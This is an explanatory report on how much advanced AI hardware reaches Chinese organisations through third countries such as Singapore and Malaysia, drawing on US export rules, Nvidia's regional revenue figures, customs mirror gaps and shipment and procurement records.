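# How much advanced AI hardware reaches Chinese organisations through third countries

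## What is being counted, and how does a chip reach a Chinese user?

Advanced AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the foreign ones that Chinese buyers want. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most capable chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused to grant one. Chinese organisations have continued to acquire these chips or rent time on them, and much of this business passes through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and other third countries. No government or company publishes a count of it. Researchers, journalists and investors estimate it from accounts, trade records and court papers, and they often reach different totals because they count different things.

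The size of the flow bears on whether the export controls work. If smugglers carry large numbers of chips into China, enforcement is weak. If Chinese firms instead rent the same chips in Malaysia, every exporter may have obeyed the law, and only a change in the law would stop the rentals. Whether a given figure counts as success or failure also depends on the aim of the controls. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) find that Washington has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

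Forecasts of Chinese AI also depend on the figure. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, notes that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its best-known models largely on Nvidia chips it could buy legally. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, never money.

### The controls from 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced its first broad restrictions on AI chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and goods for supercomputers. In response, Nvidia released the H800, a version of its H100 chip altered slightly to stay within the limits. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese firms could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before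 the US blocked its sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. It rewrote the performance limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries, though not to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever it took delivery, and BIS would refuse by default. On cloud rental, BIS only asked for public comments on the risks, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

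Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker chip, to comply with the new limits. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the US government had told it on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence too, citing the risk that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s during the quarter and had taken a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Nvidia's accounts to late October 2025, puts H20 revenue under the new licences at only about $50 million.

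On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would also allow sales to China of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now judges licence applications for chips of this class case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, which exposes them to a 25% import tariff when they enter the country.

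The reopening covers only chips shipped from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. The policy has led to few sales so far. China has restricted purchases, and Nvidia (2026) reported that shipments under the H200 licences made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026.

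### One server, from Nvidia to a tenant

Suppose Nvidia sells eight chips, the usual number in a large AI server, to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker now owns the chips, and Nvidia books the sale. Nvidia records the server maker as a "direct customer", a category that also includes distributors and cloud companies that buy for themselves. Nvidia may well have an idea of who wants the finished server, but it estimates its revenue from indirect customers, those who buy through someone else, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

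The server maker mounts the chips in a chassis with memory and cooling and sells the machine to a distributor in Singapore. It knows the distributor and normally has paperwork that names an end user. The usefulness of that paperwork depends on how carefully the server maker checks it. US rules require exporters to investigate warning signs and not to deliberately avoid learning of them. In one case, prosecutors allege that three men used fake end-user certificates and phony buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). One company's compliance checks stopped that order.

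The distributor sends the server to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, which buys and installs it. Often one firm owns the building and another owns the machines. The distributor knows who paid and where the crate went, but in smuggling cases even this information can be misleading. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's survey of recent prosecutions, describes a California company that allegedly listed freight forwarders as the final recipients of its chips and took payment from firms in China that did not appear on the shipping papers.

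The last party in the chain is the tenant, such as a Chinese internet company that rents the server over a network. The tenant is the end user, but it neither owns nor imports the hardware. The operator knows the name on the contract, meters usage for billing and can cut off access. But that name may belong to another intermediary, and Tang and Tran cite reports of China-linked users who hid their identities this way. Only the tenant knows for certain what the chips are computing. The January 2026 rule requires licence applicants to list remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries, but this applies only to licensed shipments of H200-class chips to China, not to a sale to a Malaysian-owned operator.

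### Four flows

Computing power reaches Chinese users by four routes, whose legal positions differ and have changed over time.

| Flow | Where the chips run | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct legal sales | China | Mostly unrestricted before October 2022. Afterwards the H800 needed no licence until November 2023, nor the H20 until April 2025. H200 sales possible under licence since January 2026 |
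| Smuggled chips | China | Unlawful for controlled models since October 2022 |
| Chips owned abroad by China-linked firms | Third countries | Generally lawful before November 2023. Since then, a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for controlled models and can expect refusal; a firm with only Chinese shareholders or lenders may not |
| Offshore rental | Outside China | Generally lawful, subject to end-use limits and sanctions screening, until a November 2026 rule required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

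People often call the first of these "licensed sales", which is misleading for most of the period because Nvidia sold nearly all its H20s without needing a licence. The legality of a sale could also depend on what happened to the chips after delivery. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that a pending order for 1.3 million H20s probably broke an older ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers. To stay under the ban's threshold, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over around 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700. Smuggling chips into China breaks US law, but Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is legal there, which is why dealers advertise and journalists can find them.

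Adding the flows together risks counting some chips twice. If a Chinese-owned cloud company in Malaysia rents its machines to a firm in Beijing, the same chips fall under both foreign ownership and offshore rental. If a server is smuggled from a Malaysian data centre to Shenzhen, one researcher may count it as overseas capacity and another as smuggling. A total that combines smuggled and rented chips also needs to state the date or period it covers, because a smuggled chip stays in China for its working life, whereas a tenant may rent one for only three months.

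Chinese firms can also substitute one route for another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on cloud access would push some firms towards buying hardware, including on the grey market, and that plentiful H200s would reduce demand for rented capacity. A fall in one flow is therefore weak evidence that the total has fallen.

### Chips, dollars and H100-equivalents

Estimates use at least four units. The simplest is the number of chips, but this counts a five-year-old model the same as a new one. Indictments usually give server value, which is the price of complete machines. Nvidia revenue is the part of that price that goes to Nvidia. The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's speed at dense 8-bit operations, a standard kind of arithmetic, by that of one H100. Epoch's list of smuggling cases implies that the older A100 equals about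 0.3 H100e and the newer B200 about 2.5.

One batch from that list shows how dollar values convert to chip counts. US prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company towards China; the co-founder among them has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI counts this as roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other 40,000 are H100s at $25,000 each, the server makers' price used in two other entries on the list, they account for $1.0 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion works out at $37,500 per B200.

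| Unit | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 H100 + 40,000 B200 | 80,000 |
| H100e | 40,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 2.5 | 140,000 |
| Server value | 40,000 × $25,000 + 40,000 × $37,500 | $2.5 billion |
| Resale value in China | 1.5 to 2 times server value | $3.75 to $5 billion |
| Nvidia revenue | 80% of server value (an assumption) | $2.0 billion |

When only the dollar value is known, estimates of chip count and computing capacity depend a good deal on the mix of chips. The whole $2.5 billion would have bought 100,000 H100s (100,000 H100e) or about 67,000 B200s (about 167,000 H100e), which is a third fewer chips but two-thirds more capacity.

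The batch's share of Nvidia's business depends on which revenue figure is used. The $2.0 billion is 0.9% of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its fiscal year to January 2026, and 1.7% of its $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Some analysts instead use compute revenue, meaning data-centre revenue without networking equipment, which gives a larger share because it is smaller than total revenue.

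Counting in H100e also introduces a bias, because it understates the H20's value for inference, the running of a model after training. Epoch AI counts China's earlier legal imports of nearly $18 billion of H20s as only 220,000 H100e. The Institute for Progress put the pending order of 1.3 million H20s at $16 billion, or about $12,300 a chip. At that price, the earlier imports would have been close to 1.5 million chips, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. Yet the Institute for Progress rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. For a company that mainly wants to serve a chatbot to customers, the H100e figure therefore understates those imports roughly eightfold.

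### What makes a chip "China-linked"?

In the quarter to July 2026, direct customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue, or 8%. Shipments to China of data-centre chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The difference may include graphics cards and other goods outside the controls, as well as goods delivered to Chinese companies abroad. Nvidia's accounts do not separate the two, and the company warns that a customer's headquarters, the shipping address and the end customer's location may differ.

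The count depends on the test used, as an imaginary cluster of 1,000 chips in Malaysia shows. A Taiwanese server maker supplied the cluster to a company headquartered in Singapore, which raised most of its money from a Chinese investor. The company rents 600 of the chips to a firm in Hangzhou and 400 to one in Osaka. None of the chips count as Chinese by the location of the hardware, the customer of record or the owner's headquarters. By source of finance all 1,000 are China-linked, and by end user 600 are. If the investor's stake is large enough to make it the owner's ultimate parent, the headquarters-or-parent test in US law also gives 1,000, and the Singapore company needed a licence to buy the chips.

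## What do Nvidia's accounts say about where its chips go?

Nvidia publishes its revenue by region every quarter, and most estimates of China's share of its business start from that table. When AI servers are sold in Asia, the billing address, the customer's headquarters, the delivery address and the end user may be in four different countries. Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address until mid-2025 and now sorts it by the customer's headquarters. It publishes no full breakdown by place of delivery or location of the end user.

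### One year on two maps

The billing address can be a poor guide to where chips go, because a multinational may buy through one office and run data centres in several other countries. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia switched to assigning revenue by customers' headquarters. In its next annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, Nvidia called this "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". It also restated earlier years, so there are two sets of figures for fiscal 2025, the year to 26 January 2025. The table compares the restated figures with the original ones, in billions of dollars.

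| Region | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

China's figure is $7.9 billion, or 46%, higher on the new basis. Companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong must therefore have been billed at least that much at addresses elsewhere. The true amount may be larger, because the switch also removes the Chinese offices of foreign companies from the China line. The two tables do not show which countries those bills went to, or therefore how much of the $7.9 billion came from the Singapore line. They are not evidence of illegal sales, since Chinese firms could buy the H20 without a licence throughout fiscal 2025 and also buy graphics cards and networking equipment.

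The headquarters method has the opposite error. Lenovo, a computer maker headquartered in Hong Kong, sells Nvidia-based servers around the world. If Nvidia classes Lenovo by that address, the chips in a server Lenovo builds for a European bank count towards Nvidia's China revenue.

### The newest figures

Nvidia's filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026 divides revenue among three named places and a remainder. The table compares that quarter with the previous one and with the same quarter a year earlier, in billions of dollars. The previous quarter's figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

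| Customer headquarters | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 8.9 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 46.7 | 81.6 | 96.2 |

"Other" covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Europe, Japan and the rest of the world, yet it makes up only 1.3% of revenue. The share is low because few of the companies that buy directly from Nvidia have their headquarters in those places, and it does not mean that few chips go there. When a Malaysian data-centre operator orders from a Taiwanese server maker, the revenue appears under Taiwan, regardless of who later rents the machines.

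Taiwan's figure more than doubled between April and July 2026, an increase of $15 billion, while the US figure fell by 6%. Over the same three months, Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers, the largest cloud companies, rose by 13%. This may be because American cloud companies placed more of their orders through Taiwanese manufacturers, though the filing does not give a reason. If so, billions of dollars moved from the US figure to Taiwan's because a different company signed the purchase order, and the chips may still have gone to the same American data centres.

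Nvidia can trace demand to companies that rent its chips through cloud services, at least when those companies are very large. In the same filing, it estimates that one unnamed AI company, which may never have bought a chip, contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It gives no comparable estimate for Chinese organisations that rent cloud services.

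### Singapore: $23.7 billion billed, little delivered

Under the old method, Nvidia reported Singapore revenue separately, and the figure began to attract attention in late 2023. Customers with a Singapore billing address accounted for $2.7 billion in the quarter to October 2023, about 15% of Nvidia's revenue. The annual figure rose from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $6.8 billion in fiscal 2024 and $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025. This tenfold increase took Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue from 8% to 18%, even as total revenue grew almost fivefold.

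Two years after the first US chip controls, Nvidia's accounts showed more revenue from Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, than from Taiwan, the centre of the server industry. The timing looked suspicious, and after DeepSeek's models became famous in January 2025, members of the US Congress called for closer scrutiny of Singapore as a possible route to China.

In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. He explained that global companies commonly centralise their billing in a hub and have the goods sent elsewhere. Nvidia gave a similar explanation in its annual report for fiscal 2025 and put shipments to Singapore at under 2% of revenue.

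In August 2025 Nvidia reported that Singapore made up 22% of billed revenue in the quarter to July because customers had centralised their invoicing there. It added that over 99% of the controlled data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. The 99% figure covers only chips that need an export licence for China.

These replies show that the Singapore line measures billing, not chips delivered to Singapore or sent on to China. If the minister's figure is applied to fiscal 2025, Nvidia delivered less than $1.3 billion of goods to Singapore and billed $23.7 billion there, so at least 94% of the billed amount was for goods that went elsewhere. With Nvidia's looser limit of 2%, the share is still at least 89%. Multiplying the Singapore line by an assumed smuggling rate therefore doesn't give a sound estimate of the chips reaching China.

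Neither Nvidia nor the minister published a list of where the goods went. A shipment billed to Singapore could have gone to a data centre in Texas, a server factory in Taiwan or a cloud company in Malaysia, and any of these would be consistent with both replies.

Chips sold to a US-based customer may also end up with users outside the US. Supermicro, whose staff allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of servers towards China, has its headquarters in California. All of those servers could contain chips that Nvidia sold to a US-based customer. If Nvidia instead meant that the end customers were American, its statement covers more, but its accuracy depends on what those customers and the server makers told Nvidia about the destination.

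Nvidia's figures also do not capture resale. A Singapore distributor that buys finished servers from a manufacturer could sell every one to a smuggler without changing either the Singapore line or the 99% figure. It is unclear whether the minister's count of deliveries includes servers that other companies built with Nvidia's chips.

A small percentage of Nvidia's sales can still be many chips. Suppose Nvidia receives $30,000 for each B200, which is 80% of the server price implied by the Supermicro case. If the 99% figure had applied to everything billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025, the remaining 1% would have been worth up to $237 million, or about 8,000 chips. Deliveries to Singapore worth just under 1% of Nvidia's total revenue would equal about 43,000 chips. Both counts are upper limits, not estimates, and the actual deliveries included other products. Tan told parliament that the deliveries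 went mainly to large companies and the government. But the known smuggling cases also involve thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so these small shares of revenue don't rule out a significant leak.

Nvidia's switch to reporting revenue by customers' headquarters has since removed the separate line for Singapore. For the quarter to July 2025, the old method put 22% of revenue there, or about $10 billion. The new method puts $1.0 billion for the same quarter under "Other", which includes Singapore and most of the world. The new table avoids the misunderstanding about Singapore, but outsiders can no longer see whether billing there is still growing.

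### From California to Jakarta to Shanghai

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a sale that shows how much the four locations can differ. Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, for about 2,300 in total. Indosat's customer for the servers was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, which would use them remotely while they stayed in Indonesia.

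On the same assumption that Nvidia receives 80% of the server price, its revenue from the deal was about $80 million. The entry in the accounts depends on the method:

| Method | What it locates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | The office that pays Nvidia | United States, if Aivres paid from California |
| Headquarters | The direct customer, Aivres | United States |
| Nvidia's delivery | The factory that assembles the racks | Wherever that factory is |
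| Final delivery | The data centre | Indonesia |
| End user | INF Tech | China |

Neither of the methods that Nvidia has used for its published table assigns any revenue from this sale to Indonesia or China. The revenue may not belong under the United States either. If a Taiwanese contract manufacturer bought the chips and built the racks for Aivres, that manufacturer was Nvidia's direct customer and the revenue belongs under Taiwan.

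The place of delivery is ambiguous too, because Nvidia ships components to a factory and the server maker ships finished racks to the buyer. A figure for "shipments to Indonesia" based on Nvidia's records might leave out all 2,300 chips, while a count of machines in Indonesian data centres would include them. Only counting by end user would link the chips to China, and that requires knowing who Indosat's tenant is. The tenant's name need not appear in any contract between Nvidia and Aivres.

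Suppose Aivres had paid for the chips in this deal through an office in Singapore. Nvidia would have recorded revenue from controlled data-centre chips, billed to Singapore, for a customer based in the United States. If "customer" in the Singapore reply means the direct customer, the sale would have counted towards the 99%, although a company in Shanghai was to use every chip. US rules generally allowed this type of transaction at the time, so a compliance check that found nothing illegal would not have shown that the user was outside China.

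The $80 million sale equals 0.04% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue. It would take 27 deals of this size to reach 1%, and all 27 could go unnoticed in the US revenue figure. One documented case is not enough to tell how common such deals are, but it does show that Nvidia's regional table would look the same whether they were rare or frequent.

### In what sense did the China business fall to zero?

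In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with his claim for its own sales of those chips into China. Nvidia described H20 sales as "insignificant" in its finance commentary for the quarter to October 2025, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. It earned about $50 million from them, less than 0.1% of that quarter's $57.0 billion revenue.

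Sales remained very low into the following summer. Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its May 2026 forecast, and again in August. As demand for the H200 weakened, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027 for surplus stock and purchase commitments. It then shipped only a fraction of what its US licences allowed.

Nvidia's China business as a whole never fell to zero. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong brought in $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. About $13.6 billion of this came in the first half, which included the last large H20 sales, and $6.0 billion came in the second half, when Huang made his statement. The second-half sales were about 5% of Nvidia's revenue for that period, down from 19% in fiscal 2025.

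By the quarter to July 2026 the figure was back up to $7.9 billion. Hopper chips shipped to China account for less than $0.9 billion of that. Graphics cards are unlikely to account for the other $7 billion or so, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything outside data centres, including PCs and workstations, was $7.2 billion. Companies with headquarters in China would have had to buy more than 97% of those products. Much of the $7 billion was therefore probably data-centre equipment. It could be networking gear, processors not covered by the export controls, or servers that companies such as Lenovo built for customers abroad. These possibilities would have given China very different amounts of computing power.

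Even in the narrow sense, the figure did not stay at zero. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive when Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Five days later she told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China but had since stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) identifies them as licensed Hopper chips sold in the latest quarter, and adds that Nvidia has again left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

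The $2.4 billion in licensed sales was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026. In August, Nvidia had forecast total revenue of about $108.0 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the licensed sales made up nearly a third of the difference. The zero for China was a cautious planning assumption about a market in which either government could block a sale. Treating it as a measure of Nvidia's sales there would have understated them by $2.4 billion that quarter.

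Huang's figure of zero also excludes chips that Chinese companies use outside China. The *Journal*'s account of the Indosat deal, published a month after he spoke, is consistent with that figure because Nvidia had sold nothing to INF Tech and the racks were in Indonesia.

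## What do customs, shipping and procurement records show?

Nvidia's accounts cover only sales to its first customer, but customs offices record hardware that crosses borders. An AI server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China can leave four entries: a Taiwanese export, a Malaysian import, a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. Researchers look for smuggling where these entries do not match. They also search individual shipping records, public tenders and invoices, which give more detail about each batch but cover far fewer batches.

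### How to calculate a mirror gap

The method starts with a customs code. Most countries use the Harmonized System, which gives each type of product the same six-digit code in every country that uses it. Heading 8471 covers computers, including processing units under 8471.50, where many servers are classified, and laptops under 8471.30. Circuit boards with processors on them usually count as computer parts, under 8473.30, and bare chips fall under heading 8542. The six-digit codes don't distinguish a $300,000 AI server from an ordinary $10,000 one.

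The researcher then chooses two countries and a period, and compares the total exports the first country reports to the second under the chosen codes with the total imports the second reports from the first. The mirror gap is the import total minus the export total. The gap would be close to zero if both countries kept complete records by the same rules.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of servers traded from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

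A gap in this direction fits smuggling. A smuggler in Malaysia has a motive to mislabel controlled chips, while the buyer in China usually has less to hide because China does not enforce US export controls. The same shipment can therefore appear as computer parts in Malaysia's export records and as servers in China's import records.

At the server prices used earlier, $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100s or about 85,000 B200s. That is 128,000 to 213,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling to the end of 2025. If Chinese importers declared grey-market resale prices, the number of chips would be a third to a half lower. The volume is physically plausible, since at eight chips per server it comes to 15 to 22 servers a day.

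### Innocent explanations for the $3.2 billion

Freight accounts for very little of the gap. Countries normally value exports at the port of departure, but add freight and insurance to the value of imports. Even a generous allowance of 10% would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion. Shipping delays also explain little, because over two years they affect only shipments at the start and end of the period, such as servers that leave in late December and may arrive in January. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a full month's delay would typically shift the equivalent of 5% of the gap.

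A much bigger problem is that countries use different rules to name the trading partner. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records imports by country of origin, where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by destination. If China's $3.8 billion follows the origin rule, it consists of servers that importers declared as Malaysian-made. The table shows how different routes would then affect the gap, assuming that Malaysia, like Taiwan, records the destination.

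| Route of the server | Malaysia's record | China's record | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in Malaysia, shipped to China as a server | Server export to China | Server import from Malaysia | None |
| Made in Malaysia, sold through Hong Kong | Server export to Hong Kong | Server import from Malaysia | Widens it |
| Made in Malaysia, shipped to China as "components" | Export of parts | Server import from Malaysia | Widens it |
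| Made in Taiwan, smuggled through Malaysia | Export of parts, or nothing | Server import from Taiwan | None |
| Made in Taiwan, smuggled through Malaysia, declared in China as Malaysian | Export of parts, or nothing | Server import from Malaysia | Widens it |

The second route can be entirely lawful, and Malaysia makes enough servers for it to matter. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there in late 2024, and that capacity can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a rack were worth $760,000 on average, one month's output at full capacity would be worth as much as everything China recorded over two years.

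Transit is a weaker explanation for the gap. United Nations guidelines recommend that countries leave goods in simple transit out of their trade statistics, so a shipment that only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur may not appear in Malaysia's export records. But transit does not change where a server was made, so it can widen the gap only if someone in China enters the last stop as the country of origin.

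The customs code also includes servers that companies could lawfully sell to China. Most ordinary servers need no US licence, and until April 2025 neither did servers with the H20 chip. The gap equals 18% of China's nearly $18 billion of H20 imports, so H20 servers could account for all of it, although local server makers may have imported many of those chips on boards and built the servers themselves. But a lawful seller has little reason to hide an export, so lawful sales explain the gap only if something else, such as a sale through Hong Kong, keeps the servers out of Malaysia's recorded exports to China.

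Indirect sales of Malaysian-made servers are thus the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. Researchers could test it by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to explain the gap. They could also use monthly figures to check whether the gap widened soon after 14 July 2025. On that date Malaysia began requiring a permit, and at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Exporters had less reason to mislead Malaysian customs before then, so a wider gap soon afterwards would point to concealment.

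The $3.2 billion figure could be above or below the true value of smuggling through Malaysia. It may include lawful servers, but it leaves out servers that the Chinese importer also misdescribed and probably most servers made in Taiwan.

### A 75-fold gap and a $400,000 server

The mismatch is far larger between Taiwan and China. Nanos and colleagues report that the value of servers China records from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of this gap follows from the origin rule. Any server that Taiwan ships to Malaysia, Hong Kong or the United States adds to the gap if it later reaches China, including an ordinary office server from a Hong Kong wholesaler. The ratio strongly suggests that Taiwanese servers often reach China through other places, but it is weak evidence about AI chips because it also counts servers without them.

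SemiAnalysis looks for AI servers within the total by dividing the value of the trade by the number of units. The average for Malaysia and Indonesia is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, even with ordinary servers included. At the prices used earlier, a server with eight H100s costs about $200,000 and one with eight B200s about $300,000. An average above both prices is strong evidence that AI hardware makes up most of the value.

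Most of the machines could still be ordinary servers. A rack like those in the Indosat deal costs about $3.1 million, and a customs form may list it as a single unit. One such rack and seven ordinary servers at $10,000 each would average about $400,000 per unit, with AI hardware making up 98% of the value but only one of the eight units.

The average price rose steeply only in 2026, so it does not show what made up Juniewicz's gap for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more from public statistics alone. That is over three times Juniewicz's two-year gap, though the two figures may cover different routes. SemiAnalysis sells detailed data on this trade and so benefits from interest in it, but other researchers can check the official statistics. The $11 billion figure leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues also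 believe that the largest source of chips is re-export from the United States, which a study of Southeast Asian trade would miss.

### What does a surge of imports prove?

Taiwan shipped $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), citing Taiwan's trade administration, gives $2.40 billion for the same month, 28% higher. The difference may come from the choice of customs codes or a later revision.

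TrendForce also relays a post on X, based on Taiwanese government data, about graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. According to the post, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The category probably includes more than GPUs, since the six-digit codes do not isolate AI chips. Malaysia's own summaries are even less specific. The Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026), for example, attributes RM8.9 billion of import growth to "E&E products", meaning all electrical and electronic goods.

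Despite these uncertainties, the figures show that Malaysia received more than enough hardware to supply the trade Juniewicz suspects. The GPU figures for the 16 months to April 2025 total $11.3 billion, three and a half times the mirror gap, but they do not show where the hardware went next.

Malaysia had plenty of lawful uses for the imported hardware. TrendForce notes that Alibaba Cloud opened its third data centre in the country in July 2025, and that Microsoft was preparing three of its own. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The Johor factories also import parts and export finished racks, so some of the hardware soon left for customers elsewhere. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a US rule due to take effect on 15 May 2025 would have capped the number of AI chips Malaysia could buy. The US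 government dropped the rule two days before that date.

A running balance would be more informative than the surge itself. Adding imports to local production, then subtracting exports and the machines in known data centres, leaves the hardware that nobody has located. Nanos and colleagues make this comparison worldwide and find that the countries in the supply chain ship significantly more GPUs than data centres outside China report having. The result depends on a complete count of data centres, because hardware in an unreported one in Johor would add to the remainder just as smuggled hardware would.

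Physical deliveries to Singapore appear to have been much smaller than those to Malaysia. The minister's statement to parliament implies that Nvidia delivered less than $1.3 billion of goods to Singapore in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the GPU figure for Malaysia in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers Nvidia's products and the second covers a customs category. Singapore's trade statistics list re-exports separately from domestic exports, which makes its role as a transit port easier to see. But like other countries' figures, they combine AI servers with laptops and storage devices under heading 8471.

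### Fifty shipments and 56 chips

Records of individual shipments can include details that national totals lack, such as the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

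A smaller investigation by the research group All Eyes on Wagner covers six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 in total. A Vietnamese company sent 8 A100s to a Hong Kong firm in July 2024 and 16 more in October. These two customs entries look like diversion only because the investigators traced both companies to the same Chinese electronics group.

The investigation traced less of the supply chain in Malaysia. Two consignments flew to a company in Chengdu in February and March 2025, but the recorded sender was a freight forwarder, so All Eyes on Wagner could not identify the supplier. One label read "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The sender may have been trying to disguise an H100, or a clerk may have made a mistake.

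Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, so researchers can look for chips that have reached buyers in China. In 2024 C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that period universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers not licensed to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals.

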